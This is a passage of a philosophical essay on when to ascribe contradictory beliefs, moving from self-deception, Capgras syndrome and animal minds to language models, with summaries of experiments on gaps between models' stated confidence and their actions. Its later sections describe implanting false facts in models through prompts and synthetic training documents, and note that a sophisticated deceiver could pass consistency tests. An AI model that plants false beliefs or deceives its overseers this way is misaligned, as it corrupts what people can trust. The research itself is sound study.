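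Johnston wanted to avoid a puzzle about planning. If a self-deceiver lies to himself as he might lie to someone else, he has to carry out a trick that he knows about, and the trick seems bound to fail. One could divide his mind into a deceiver and a victim, but Porcher reports Johnston's objection that we would then have to explain how the deceiving part acquired the ability to deceive. No part of the mind has to plan a tropism. Applied to Androvna, the process would go roughly like this:

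1. She recognises that her symptoms point to cancer.
2. This makes her anxious.
3. The anxiety turns her thoughts away from the symptoms and causes her to believe that she is well.
4. The new belief reduces the anxiety.

The last step gives the process a purpose, in the sense that a seedling's bending towards the light has a purpose. But Androvna doesn't anticipate the relief and adopt the belief in order to get it. Her anxiety is not evidence that she is well, and she doesn't treat it as evidence.

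This explains how Androvna could come to believe that she is well, but it does not remove the contradiction, because the explanation starts from the unwelcome belief that makes her anxious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Johnston among the philosophers who still ascribe both beliefs to self-deceivers. Anyone who accepts rule C without exceptions has the same objection to Johnston as to the older theories.

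The proposed link between anxiety and comforting belief also has exceptions. William Talbott (1995) describes a driver, Bill, who notices that his brake pedal feels less firm than usual. Bill is anxious and badly wants the car to be in order, but he stops to check it. Othello's anxiety about Desdemona leads him to believe what he fears, which makes him more anxious. A defender of tropisms could say that anxiety produces comforting beliefs only when the person can do nothing about the danger. That would explain Bill's case but not Othello's. But the more the process depends on how much harm a comforting belief would do, the more it resembles acting for a reason.

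One of Johnston's own illustrations raises a similar doubt. Augustine confessed that he had refused to look at his wickedness and put it out of his memory. Refusing to look sounds like something Augustine did, rather than something that happened to him as bending happens to a stem.

Lynch thinks that self-deceivers act intentionally but don't intend to deceive themselves. He discusses a 1992 study in which Liberman and Chaiken replicated Kunda's caffeine study, comparing women who drank no coffee with women who drank two to seven cups a day. The coffee drinkers were again more sceptical of the article about breast disease. On Lynch's account, people in their position set out to find problems with the unwelcome evidence because they want it to be wrong, and the unwarranted belief is an unintended result. This explanation seems more plausible than a tropism for anyone who argues with the evidence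 at length, as Howard's investigators presumably did on his behalf. It is less plausible for someone who never lets the evidence come up.

### Hales's extension

When Hales rejected the contradiction strategy in 1994, he offered a theory of self-deception that extends Johnston's tropisms. Lynch includes it among the theories in which a mechanism, rather than the person's own actions, produces the self-deceptive belief. But Hales was looking for an alternative to contradictory beliefs, and a claim about how a belief arises cannot provide one on its own.

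A theory of this kind also needs a trigger for Androvna's tropism other than a lasting belief that she is dying. The trigger could be a fear, a suspicion, or a belief that disappears as the comforting one forms. And the theorist has to explain why Androvna makes a will and writes farewell letters, since otherwise rule N still supports ascribing to her the belief that she is dying.

A tropism might well directly make her change the subject when a friend mentions her health, or look away from a mark on her skin, because these are quick responses to a painful stimulus. It is unlikely to make her draft a will, since she has to list what she owns, decide who should have it and find witnesses, and each step depends on what she knows and wants. So the behaviour claim fits the avoidance much better than the preparations. Setting the avoidance aside would weaken the case that she believes she is well,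 which is the belief a tropism was supposed to explain. Her misdescriptions of the symptoms would remain, and if they are sincere, rule A still applies to them.

*A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception* holds that a person deceives herself when she behaves in a way whose function is to mislead and ends up misled partly as a result. An example might be a friend who keeps bragging that he is great at a job he does badly. These conditions don't require him to believe that he is bad at it. They describe what his bragging is for, but leave open whether he also has a reason to brag.

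Theorists who agree about the origin of a belief may disagree about how many beliefs to ascribe:

| | What produces the welcome belief | Does the person also believe the unwelcome truth? |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson on Carlos | Pain | Yes |
| Mark Johnston | Anxiety, through a tropism | Yes |
| Hales | An extended tropism | No |
| Mele | Motivated bias | Not necessarily |
| Lynch on Howard | His own actions, motivated by a wish | No |

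### Recognition without the usual feeling

Don's delusion probably has a different cause, since the thought that an impostor has replaced his wife is hardly comforting. Baghramian and Nicholson report that Mele is reluctant to treat a delusion as self-deception if a cognitive deficit produced it rather than a motive or an emotion.

Hadyn Ellis and Andrew Young proposed the best-known neuropsychological explanation of Capgras syndrome in 1990. When we see someone close to us, we identify the face and also have a slight emotional response, which shows up in the skin response that Gur and Sackeim measured. Ellis and Young suggested that Capgras patients can still identify the face but lack the emotional response. Don would see a woman who looked exactly like Katherine, without the feeling that seeing Katherine used to give him.

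Ellis and Young relied partly on evidence from the opposite condition, prosopagnosia, in which people cannot recognise familiar faces. In 1984 Russell Bauer showed a patient with prosopagnosia familiar faces and read out several names for each. The patient could not pick out the right names, but his skin tended to respond most strongly to them. If the emotional response can survive the loss of conscious recognition, people might also lose the response and still recognise faces.

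Ellis, Young and colleagues tested this in 1997 on five Capgras patients. The patients' skin responded no more to familiar faces than to unfamiliar ones, whereas people in the comparison groups responded more to familiar faces. In the same year, Hirstein and Ramachandran found a similarly weak response in DS. They also reported that he did not take his parents for impostors when he spoke to them on the telephone. We would expect this if his brain injury had affected his response to faces but not to voices. The number of patients is tiny, but the measurements do not depend on what the patients say about their families.

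A missing response is not enough to produce the delusion. In 1995 Daniel Tranel, Hanna Damasio and Antonio Damasio described patients with damage to the front of the brain who recognised familiar faces without the usual skin response, but did not believe that anyone had been replaced. Coltheart and colleagues therefore argue that Capgras patients have a second impairment, which prevents them from rejecting the idea of an impostor when the evidence is against it. This would help explain why Don repeats his claim every day for months, whereas someone with only the first impairment might say that his wife seemed strange and claim nothing more.

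All of this concerns the origin of what Don says. It supports ascribing the impostor belief to him, with brain damage as part of its cause, but it does not show that he lacks the belief that Katherine is his wife. His surviving ability to recognise her face doesn't show that he holds that belief either, because a man who thinks he is living with his wife's double also sees that she looks just like his wife.

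The missing response doesn't explain why Don comes home to dinner, and by itself it might lead us to expect him to stay away. A theorist who wants to discount the dinners as evidence of what he believes therefore has to add a claim about his behaviour, for example that he eats with Katherine out of habit. Measurements of patients' skin do not support that claim.

### The danger of explaining too much away

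Habit may be too convenient an explanation. Someone who thinks Don has only the impostor belief can explain his dinners by habit, while someone who thinks he has only the opposite belief can explain his words by brain damage. With enough such causes, a theorist could explain away every conflict case and never have to admit a mistake about what someone believed.

To discount a piece of behaviour, we need grounds for thinking that its cause produced it without involving the belief. Showing that the behaviour has a physical cause isn't enough, because all behaviour does. Illness may have caused the 84-year-old man to believe that his wife was another woman, but he still threatened to report her to the police because he believed it.

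We can sensibly require evidence of the cause other than the behaviour we want to explain. Ellis and Young's hypothesis meets this requirement, because we can measure a patient's skin response without asking about impostors. The explanation "She ignores her symptoms because of a tropism" doesn't meet it if her ignoring them is the only sign of the tropism.

But anosognosia shows that independent evidence of a cause is not enough to rule out a belief. Porcher recounts how Ramachandran asked a paralysed patient, Mrs Dodds, to clap. She moved her right hand as if it were meeting another hand in front of her, and said that she was clapping. Cold water can suspend such denials of paralysis without giving the patient any new information, which is good evidence that the state of the brain helps to maintain them. But a physical change could also remove a real belief, so this is not evidence that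 the patient doesn't believe what she says.

### Changing the information and the goals

Another requirement is that behaviour produced by a belief and a desire should usually change when the person wants something else or learns of a better way to get what they wanted. If it doesn't change, we have some reason to think the belief wasn't producing it.

Habit can make people act in ways that conflict with their beliefs, as an experiment by David Neal, Wendy Wood and colleagues (2011) shows. They gave people at a cinema popcorn that was either fresh or a week old. Those who usually ate popcorn at the cinema ate about as much stale popcorn as fresh, though they didn't like the stale popcorn. In a meeting room, people with the same habit ate less stale popcorn than fresh. So we shouldn't explain how much stale popcorn people ate at the cinema by a belief that it tasted good.

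If we offered the visitor on the glass bridge a thousand dollars to stop trembling, she would probably go on trembling, but for the same money she might well walk across slowly. By this test, her trembling is poor evidence that she thinks she is in danger. Her hurrying is better evidence, but fear alone may explain it, as with Fiona.

Behaviour that doesn't respond to a person's goals is a more useful sign that its cause is not a belief than behaviour that doesn't respond to information. People often keep a belief despite strong evidence against it, as Howard did and as most people with delusions do. If that were enough to rule out a belief as the cause of their behaviour, nobody could act on a dogmatic belief. Mrs Dodds could see that her arm was not moving and still said that it was. This suggests that something is wrong with how she forms beliefs about her arm, which concerns the origin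 of the belief.

In Ramachandran's prize experiment, patients with anosognosia nearly always chose the task with the larger prize, so their behaviour did respond to goals. This is good reason to ascribe to them the belief that both hands work, even if brain damage produced that belief. The evidence for the opposite belief is weaker. Porcher reports Hirstein's suggestion that if the brain does represent the paralysis, it does so subpersonally, in a process the person cannot consciously access. A representation that does not influence which task a patient chooses, even with a prize at stake, does little of what a belief would do.

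Which explanation fits Androvna depends on facts that Rorty's story does not include. In 2006 Dawson and colleagues found that people are less inclined to seek information about a disease when they think it is untreatable, and that its severity matters less. This suggests that avoidance often depends on whether the information would be useful. If Androvna booked a scan after a journal announced a new treatment for her cancer, her earlier neglect probably had a reason, such as not wanting to learn something she could do nothing about. She could have had that reason without believing that she was well. If she still misread her symptoms when a scan might save her life, that would support either a tropism or a firm belief that she was well. Deciding between those would require independent evidence of the tropism, for example that she turned away just as quickly from descriptions of cancers she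 knew she didn't have.

Katherine could tell Don that she was having dinner at a restaurant across town. If he sat down in the empty kitchen at the usual time, habit would be a good explanation. If he drove to the restaurant, we would have to ascribe some beliefs and desires to explain the trip, but not necessarily the belief that she was his wife, since he might just want company. So the behaviour claim can fail without restoring the case for contradictory beliefs.

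### Leaving the intentional stance

In Dennett's terms, explaining behaviour by a non-intentional cause means leaving the intentional stance. When an observer can no longer predict a system by treating it as rational, she can switch to the design stance or the physical stance. Explaining behaviour as a tropism uses the design stance, since a tropism has a purpose but involves no reasoning. We need the physical stance to explain the missing skin response as a result of damaged tissue.

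One failed prediction does not justify changing stance. A friend who expected Androvna to order a scan may have been wrong about what she wanted, and should first try ascribing other beliefs and desires to her. The friend should change stance only if the other stance allows better predictions. It does allow better predictions in the case of the trembling on the bridge, because the observer can predict that the visitor will tremble whatever anyone tells her or offers her.

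Porcher goes further and holds that anosognosia and clinical delusions in general are often "simply not amenable to personal-level description ...", meaning explanation by what the person believes and wants. This seems too sweeping for the patients in the prize experiment. An observer who ascribed to them the belief that both hands worked would have predicted nearly all their choices, so on Dennett's view the observer would have no reason to stop ascribing it.

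The observer also doesn't have to change stance for everything a person does. She can use the visitor's beliefs and desires to predict which side of the canyon the visitor is heading for, and the visitor's fear to predict that her palms will sweat on the way. Don's life would be harder to divide up like this. If the observer had to explain the meals, the cinema and the shared bed by habit, she would be treating most of his life at home as automatic, when he may simply like the woman he lives with.

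## Animals, machines and language models

Don can at least tell his doctors what he thinks of Katherine, which a dog could not do. A language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more, will generate opinions on almost any topic, but it is unclear whether any of them are sincere. Rules A and N suit people, who both talk and act, so applying them to anything else takes some care.

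### Subjects that cannot speak

Animals make no avowals, so rule A never applies to them, and ranking words above actions makes no difference in their case. Anyone who ascribes beliefs to an animal has to rely on rule N.

Davidson thought that even this was a mistake. In 1982 he discussed a story of Norman Malcolm's about a dog that chases a cat towards an oak. At the last moment the cat swerves and climbs a maple, but the dog misses the swerve and barks up the oak. Malcolm found it natural to say that the dog thinks the cat is up the oak. Davidson argued that the dog has no beliefs at all:

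1. A creature has beliefs only if it has the concept of belief.
2. A creature has the concept of belief only if it has a language.
3. Dogs have no language, so they have no beliefs.

Davidson supported line 1 with an argument about surprise. A man who thinks there is a coin in his pocket and then finds the pocket empty is surprised because he realises that his belief was false. To realise this, he needs the idea of a belief as something that can be true or false. As for line 2, Davidson thought that people grasp the difference between how things are and how they take them to be by comparing their reactions with other people's, and that they need language to do so.

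Line 1 seems too demanding. If the dog saw the cat in the maple, it would run over and bark there instead, correcting its mistake about the cat without thinking about its own beliefs.

Albahari argues on similar grounds that animals have beliefs. She describes a hungry cat, Woozsh, who meows and paws at the can when his owner opens the fridge, and who becomes frantic if the food does not arrive. He behaves as someone would who wanted food and believed it was there. Albahari also considers a frog that snaps at a small metal pellet. The frog has mistaken the pellet for food, whereas an alief cannot be mistaken in this way because it responds only to appearances. She concludes that the frog's state is a belief and differs from human belief only in degree, since both have the function of tracking how things are. The cat is the more convincing example, because what he takes to be in the fridge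 affects whether he begs, waits or becomes frantic, while the frog's state may produce only the snap.

Stich raised a different worry in 1979, about whether we can say what animals believe. Suppose Fido digs where he buried a bone. We might say that he believes there is a bone there, but he doesn't know that bones come from skeletons, and he might dig just as eagerly for a rubber one that smelled right. Yet no other English word seems to fit better than "bone". This is a particular problem when an animal's beliefs seem to conflict, because we can't say that two beliefs contradict each other if we can't say what either of them is.

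Dennett replies that we should not expect that much precision. English can express finer distinctions than a dog can make, so any sentence we choose will only approximate the dog's state of mind. "Fido believes there is something good to chew under the roses" is accurate enough to predict where he will dig. This reply also helps with the problem about contradiction, because an observer can choose a rough proposition that matches the distinctions the animal does make, then check whether some of its behaviour supports that proposition and some supports its denial.

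In an experiment published in 1982, the psychologist Christopher Adams trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then put them off the pellets by pairing the pellets with a drug that made the rats ill. When he returned the rats to the lever, those that had earned 100 pellets in training pressed it less than before. Those that had earned 500 kept pressing, although they would no longer eat the pellets.

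Let p be the proposition that the lever brings something worth eating. The heavily trained rats' pressing supports ascribing the belief that p, and their refusal of the pellets supports ascribing the belief that not-p. We can't ask the rats, and neither ranking settles the case, because both treat non-verbal behaviour only as a whole. But under rule N we look for the best explanation of each piece of behaviour, and habit explains the pressing better than a belief does, which leaves only the evidence for not-p. We know independently how much practice the rats had, and they kept pressing after the pellets lost their value, much as people in the cinema went on eating stale popcorn.

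Simple machines are an easier case. Dennett is willing to ascribe a few beliefs to a thermostat, such as that the room is too cold. If a faulty system runs the heating and the air conditioning at the same time, we could say that it believes the building is too cold and also believes it is too warm. But an engineer who finds that the two controls have sensors in different rooms can predict everything the system does, including what will happen if someone opens a window in one of the rooms. Ascribing beliefs to the system adds nothing to her account, so the question whether those beliefs contradict each other doesn't arise.

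### Statements that may not be avowals

A language model produces many statements, but rule A applies only to sincere ones. We judge Don sincere because he doesn't appear to want to deceive anyone and isn't joking or reciting. It is much harder to tell whether a model has intentions and, if so, what they are.

Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meanings only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. If they are right, a model never avows anything, and rule A applies to it no more than to a rat. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, asks whether models have anything like the reasons people have for answering questions. People answer because they want something, such as to be helpful.

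An observer can treat a model's statements as one more kind of behaviour without settling whether they are sincere. A statement is then evidence of belief if it helps to predict what else the model will do. The rest of a model's behaviour is often text too. For example, it accepts a bet by writing that it accepts. But using words can also be an action, as when a person phones a broker and says "sell". We can still distinguish a model's report that an event is 60% likely from its choice of an option whose value depends on the event. But the choice is weaker evidence than a person's would be, because it is unclear whether a model cares about losing imaginary points.

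Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for beliefs both in a model's internal representations and in its dispositions to act. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025) rely on prediction alone. According to their criterion, which Smolin and Wilder (2026) quote in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. They call this interpretationism, but it is closer to Dennett's own view than to the view he called interpretationism, because it doesn't mention the observer's interests.

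If a model's reports point to one belief and its choices point to the opposite one, assuming that the model is rational will lead to bad predictions, so by the criterion it may have neither belief. Experiments can measure how often this happens.

### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder asked whether a single degree of belief could explain everything a model said and chose about a question. They tested nine models in three domains, with 500 cases in each:

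- whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, given a medical and personal profile;
- whether a certain player in the party game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, given a transcript of the game so far;
- which of two versions of a social science experiment produced the higher average result, given the materials.

The model had to produce 16 outputs for each case. Three reported how likely the event was, one as a number, one as a point on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and one as a choice among five ranges. The other 13 were yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to screen the patient. For one of these decisions, the prompt gave no further instructions. For the others, it specified a probability threshold, the costs of the two kinds of error, or the terms of a bet.

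Smolin and Wilder supposed that behind all 16 outputs there was one number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief in that case. The number the model reported should be z on average, and the probability of a "yes" to decision j should rise with z:

logit Pr(yes to j) = α_j + β_j × logit(z), with β_j > 0

Here logit(x) is ln(x / (1 − x)), which maps the numbers between 0 and 1 onto all real numbers. The constant α_j helps to set how high z must be before the model is more likely to answer "yes" than "no", and β_j sets how sharply it switches from "no" to "yes" as z rises. z is assumed to be the only thing about the case that connects one answer with another.

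They fitted the constants on some cases. On other cases, they estimated z from the three reports and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then estimated z from the decisions and used it to predict the reports. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that a prediction puts in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. The most capable models scored about 0.8 to 0.95, and weaker models scored much lower.

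The result most relevant to contradictory beliefs came from a version with two numbers per case. If a model's reports expressed one belief and its decisions depended on another, the second number should have improved the predictions. It made no detectable difference in any of the 27 combinations of model and domain. This is good evidence against a general split between what these models report and what they choose. The tests could still have missed rare conflicts, because the scores average over many cases and each test was a single question rather than a long task.

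Smolin and Wilder could also predict the most capable models' decisions on a kind of question they had not used to fit the constants. They fitted the constants on two domains and two ways of presenting a decision, then predicted decisions in the remaining domain with the remaining presentation. The weaker models' decisions were much harder to predict this way.

High concordance means that a model's answers vary together, but they may still be inconsistent when taken at face value. Each decision has its own α_j in the formula, so a model could score well even if it always waited for a reported probability of 80% before doing something it should do at 20%.

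### A model that refuses a good bet

Suppose a model reports a 60% chance that a patient has kidney disease. Asked separately about a bet that gains 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 if not, it declines. At 60%, the average gain would be

0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points.

Let p be the proposition that the patient has the disease, and let q be the probability of p. The bet breaks even when 2q = 1 − q, so it pays on average whenever q is above 1/3. If any degree of belief above one half counts as a belief, the report supports ascribing the belief that p. The refusal suggests that q is below 1/3, which supports ascribing the belief that not-p.

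The second inference assumes that the model chooses only to maximise its average number of points. As with Androvna's will, an observer has to consider the stakes. If losing a point were more than three times as bad as gaining one is good, a model with 60% confidence would be right to decline. Smolin and Wilder note that such risk aversion could explain why models treat bets differently from other decisions. If the refusal has no such explanation, the responses to conflict cases apply as follows.

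One response is to ascribe both beliefs to the model, one governing its reports and the other its bets. As in Don's case, this only repeats the observation unless the second belief shows up somewhere else. A model that was only 30% confident in some part of its workings should also decline to screen the patient when the instructions set the threshold at 33.3%. If it agrees to screen, the supposed belief affects only its bets and looks more like an aversion to betting. More generally, adding a second number did not improve Smolin and Wilder's predictions, which counts against this response.

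**Ascribing neither belief** suits weak models best. When no value of z predicts what a model will do, an observer has little reason to ascribe any degree of belief to it, and Smolin and Wilder conclude that early language models are not usefully described as having beliefs. A model whose answers only partly follow a pattern is a better candidate for Schwitzgebel's in-between state. An observer could say that the model reports 60% and bets as if the figure were under 33.3%, without ascribing either belief.

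One option is to rank the evidence. Putting words first yields the belief that p, and putting deeds first yields the belief that not-p. The people in Rose and colleagues' experiments could not check which ranking better predicted Don's behaviour, but experimenters can ask a model as many further questions as they like. For the best models, Smolin and Wilder found that the single reported number was over 90% as successful at prediction as all the other answers combined. That is a reason to trust the report over one refused bet, but only for those models and this type of question. The report was a much poorer guide for weaker models.

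**Another option is to ascribe one belief and a different attitude.** Either the reported number or the refusal might express something other than a degree of belief. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) links such reports to how committed a model is to its answer. As for the refusal, Smolin and Wilder asked whether the model would recommend the bet, and an adviser who thought the bet favourable might still not recommend gambling on a patient's health.

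**The refusal may have a non-intentional cause.** Training might have made the model decline anything that its instructions describe as a bet. We can test this by raising the gain to 19 points for a loss of 1. The bet is then worth taking at any probability above 5%, so a model that reports 60% and still declines is not responding to the payoff. If it acts sensibly when the same choice is presented as a threshold or as a pair of error penalties, the wording probably caused the refusal. Smolin and Wilder found this kind of effect in the weaker models, which often needed a higher z to say "yes" to a bet than to an equivalent instruction. The effect was largely absent in the strongest models.

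The last response therefore has the most evidence behind it for the weaker models, and for the strongest ones the example seldom arises.

### When reports and actions come apart

Other experimenters have found larger gaps between what models report and what they do. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, how likely various future events were. Then they showed them a prediction market's odds and told them to bet in line with their beliefs. Nearly all the models had bet on the right side in a practice round with a fair coin, so most of them understood the task. But on the real questions, each model bet on the side its own confidence favoured at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet against it more often than not.

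A model that had put an event at 80% could reasonably lower its confidence on seeing the market price it at 30%, since the market's odds are evidence. That could explain a smaller bet on the event, but not a bet against it. Betting against it would make sense only if the model's confidence fell below 30%, and a market price of 30% is no reason to go lower than that.

When Pal and colleagues changed the goal from maximising money to maximising its logarithm, which rewards caution, the directions of each model's bets under the two goals had a correlation of around 90%. This suggests that something stable determined the bets, other than the confidence the models had reported. It need not have been a second belief about the event. A habit of backing the market's favourite, for instance, would produce consistent bets whatever the model thought about the question.

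*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes a similar gap between models' stated confidence and their decisions about whether to answer a question. Models kept answering even when heavy penalties for mistakes made it better to abstain, although their stated confidence often helped predict when they would be wrong. Because the penalties did not affect whether they answered, their answering is poor evidence that they were sure of their answers. Training that rewards answering would explain this behaviour without a conflicting belief.

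Agents also act too readily on impressive-looking material. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) examines questions whose answers nobody can know in advance. A panel of fabricated data moved an agent towards acting as much as a panel of real data did. A person who thought the fabricated panel was genuine might do the same, and we would explain that by a false belief about the panel. To show that the panel's appearance bypasses belief, an experimenter has to measure the agent's actions and its probability estimates separately, and find that the panel leads the agent to act without changing its estimate.

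Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, devised two tests of whether a reported probability could be the degree of belief behind a model's choices. Neither test assumes anything specific about what the model wants:

- The report should sum up everything relevant that the model has picked up about the case. Once we know the report, the model's action should tell us nothing more about the truth.
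- The report should guide action. As it rises, the model should move towards the actions that are better if the event is real.

Suppose a model reports a 30% chance of heart disease for each of 100 patients, but diagnoses the disease in 20 of them. If the reports reflect all the information the model has about who is ill, the disease should be no more common among those 20 than among the other 80. If it is more common, the model's diagnoses use information that its reports leave out.

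Yamin and colleagues applied the tests to four medical tasks and four systems (DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning). They asked for the probability in one conversation and the decision in another. All 16 combinations of task and system failed the first test to some degree, but the failures were mostly small. Adding the decision to the reported probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's true condition by about 5 or 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek, and by 15% for Llama. On the second test, nine combinations clearly passed, six were consistent with a weaker version of the requirement, and one clearly failed.

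These failures are not evidence of contradictory beliefs. A doctor may put ten patients' risk at "about 30%" and still worry more about two of them, because the number is a rough summary of what she has noticed. Passing the tests would not prove that a model has the degree of belief it reports either. Yamin and colleagues point out that a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could pass. Passing would show only that the model behaved just as a roughly rational agent with that degree of belief would, though by Goldstein and Lederman's criterion that may be nearly all it takes to have the belief.

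Several differences could explain why the models did so much worse in Pal and colleagues' experiment. They were older than the best ones that Smolin and Wilder tested, and they could follow the market's odds when betting. Pal and colleagues also compared reports and bets at face value, whereas Smolin and Wilder's formula could adjust for a model that was consistently too cautious. A model could therefore do badly in the prediction market and still have a high concordance.

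### Which entity has the belief

All of these comparisons assume that the report and the action come from the same subject. This is obvious with Don, but less so with a language model, which holds conversations with many thousands of people at once. What a user tells it in one conversation usually has no effect on the others.

Philosophers have proposed several candidates for the subject of the beliefs. One is the model itself, defined by its trained numerical weights. Another is an instance, which is the model as it runs in one conversation. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs. He calls each one a thread, a virtual entity bound to the memory of a conversation. The distinction between instances and threads matters when a company switches a conversation from one model to another halfway through. If the first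 model outputs p and the second outputs not-p, one subject has changed its mind on Chalmers's view, whereas there were two subjects on the instance view.

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, add personas, which are characters with fairly stable values and traits that a model can adopt. The usual persona is a helpful assistant. In long conversations about its inner life, a model may drift into another persona, which Chalmers calls Aura, and say that it is conscious. One proposal is that each stretch of a conversation in one persona is a separate mind. Another is that each persona is a single mind across all the conversations where the model adopts it.

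A minister might be in the news after a model's training has ended. Suppose one user credibly tells one instance of the model that she has resigned, while another user credibly tells a second instance that she has refused to. Each instance then answers questions and drafts letters accordingly. If instances are the subjects, there are two subjects with one belief each, like two people who read different newspapers, so there is no conflict case.

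If a persona is one mind across all its conversations, that mind believes both p and not-p. Beckmann and Butlin accept this, but they doubt that we should compare it to a person who holds contradictory beliefs at one time. They think it is no stranger for the mind's many independent branches to differ than for a person's beliefs to change over time, since different experiences explain the difference in both cases. This seems right, because no branch has access to both beliefs, so no single piece of reasoning or action could draw on both. Someone who holds this view can keep rule C by applying it to each branch separately.

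The same reasoning applies to personas within a conversation. If the assistant denies being conscious and a persona called Aura later claims to be conscious, either one subject has changed its mind or a second subject has replaced the first. Neither case involves holding contradictory beliefs at the same time.

Smolin and Wilder tried to measure how much instances of the same model differ. They had two models reason about a case five separate times, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Reports also predicted decisions better when both followed the same reasoning, though reports that followed different reasoning still had some predictive value. So instances share many beliefs because they share a model, but a single instance can reach its own opinion.

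Yamin and colleagues and Pal and colleagues asked for confidence and actions in separate conversations, which prevents the reported confidence from influencing the action. But the report could then come from an instance that reasoned its way to 60%, and the refused bet from another that reasoned its way to 30%, without either being inconsistent. Evidence of contradictory beliefs has to come from a single instance, just as evidence about Don has to show that he held both beliefs at the same time.

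An observer could abuse this point by saying that a new subject had taken over whenever a model contradicted itself, just as a theorist can explain away any awkward behaviour by calling it a habit. Goldstein and Lederman's approach guards against this. It favours subjects with simple, coherent beliefs but penalises accounts that divide the system too finely. Independent evidence of the division, such as the lack of shared memory between two conversations, is better still. For personas, researchers have begun to look for such evidence inside the model. Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which a model had drifted into the Aura persona and altered the stored traces of its earlier replies without changing the words. Asked ten times who it was, the unaltered model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", while the altered model always called itself a language model.

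### Beliefs from prompts and training

A prompt can make a language model contradict what it says elsewhere. If the prompt tells the model to play a dishonest salesman, its false statements are part of the role. But Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that a prompt may change what a model believes rather than lead it to say something it believes is false. A model that normally says a museum opens on Mondays might read a notice about repairs and then say the museum is closed. Both answers may be honest even though they conflict.

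To tell the difference, an observer needs to know how the model uses the new information and whether it would give it up. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested this with 24 false claims, such as that people usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They tried several ways of implanting each claim in a model, Llama 3.3 70B. One was to put the claim into a prompt, and another was to train the model on tens of thousands of artificial documents that took the claim to be true. They then checked three things:

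- whether the model used the claim in related tasks, such as writing the software for an oven;
- whether it kept to the claim when someone challenged it;
- whether its internal activity resembled its response to things it had learned in the ordinary way.

Prompts and training both made the model use the claims in its work. The model usually dropped claims from a prompt under pressure, such as an instruction to answer from common sense and first principles. It mostly kept trained-in claims under the same pressure, and even after a four-turn debate with another model that pointed out their contradictions. The trained-in claims look like beliefs by the standard that separated Andy's mental map from a habit, because the model combined them with a variety of goals.

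The exceptions were claims that contradicted basic knowledge. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law (it follows an inverse square law). The model used the false law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when they asked it to find the errors in a text that stated the law.

This is perhaps the clearest candidate for contradictory beliefs in a language model. Before the model answers, we can tell whether it is solving a problem or criticising a text, so the conditions are independent of the behaviour we want to predict. If we ascribe both beliefs relative to these conditions, as Elga and Rayo do with Andy, we would predict that the model uses the cube law to work out a satellite's orbit and rejects it when reviewing a student's essay.

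The model might instead believe the square law throughout and apply the cube law as a procedure it has learned for physics problems, as a student applies whatever formula the course requires. Slocum and colleagues found that the model's internal representations of such implausible claims differed from those of its genuine knowledge, which gives this reading some support. The request to find errors may also have led the model to reconsider, because it implies that there are errors. It would help to know whether a model that had just rejected the cube law would use it again in the same conversation. If it did, a single instance would show conflicting behaviour, and a change of mind would be a less likely explanation.

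More recent work has tried to make models use claims in a prompt the way they use knowledge from training. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a small model on documents about thousands of false claims, placing the relevant claim in a marked part of the prompt each time. They then put new claims in the same place. They counted a response as showing belief only if it relied on the claim without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the share of such responses rose from 9% before training to 86% after training on ten thousand claims.

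The condition about the source matters for sincerity because a model that writes "according to the facts provided" is reciting, so rule A doesn't apply to what follows. The untrained model usually did this when it went along with a false claim. But Sutradhar and Roger also tried rewarding a model directly for not mentioning the prompt, and they warn that the lack of a mention is then less reliable evidence of belief. The same is true of any evidence that developers have trained a model to produce, including its reports of confidence.

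For this reason Sutradhar and Roger also measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" were present in the model's intermediate processing while it answered. The original model showed clear signs of treating a false claim in the prompt as false, and the trained model showed almost none. But when a user pushed back, the trained model gave up the claims more often than models that had learned a single claim from documents. Sutradhar and Roger say that by "believes" they mean only that a model behaves as if it believes something. Even by that standard, whether the trained model believes a claim depends on whether a user disputes it.
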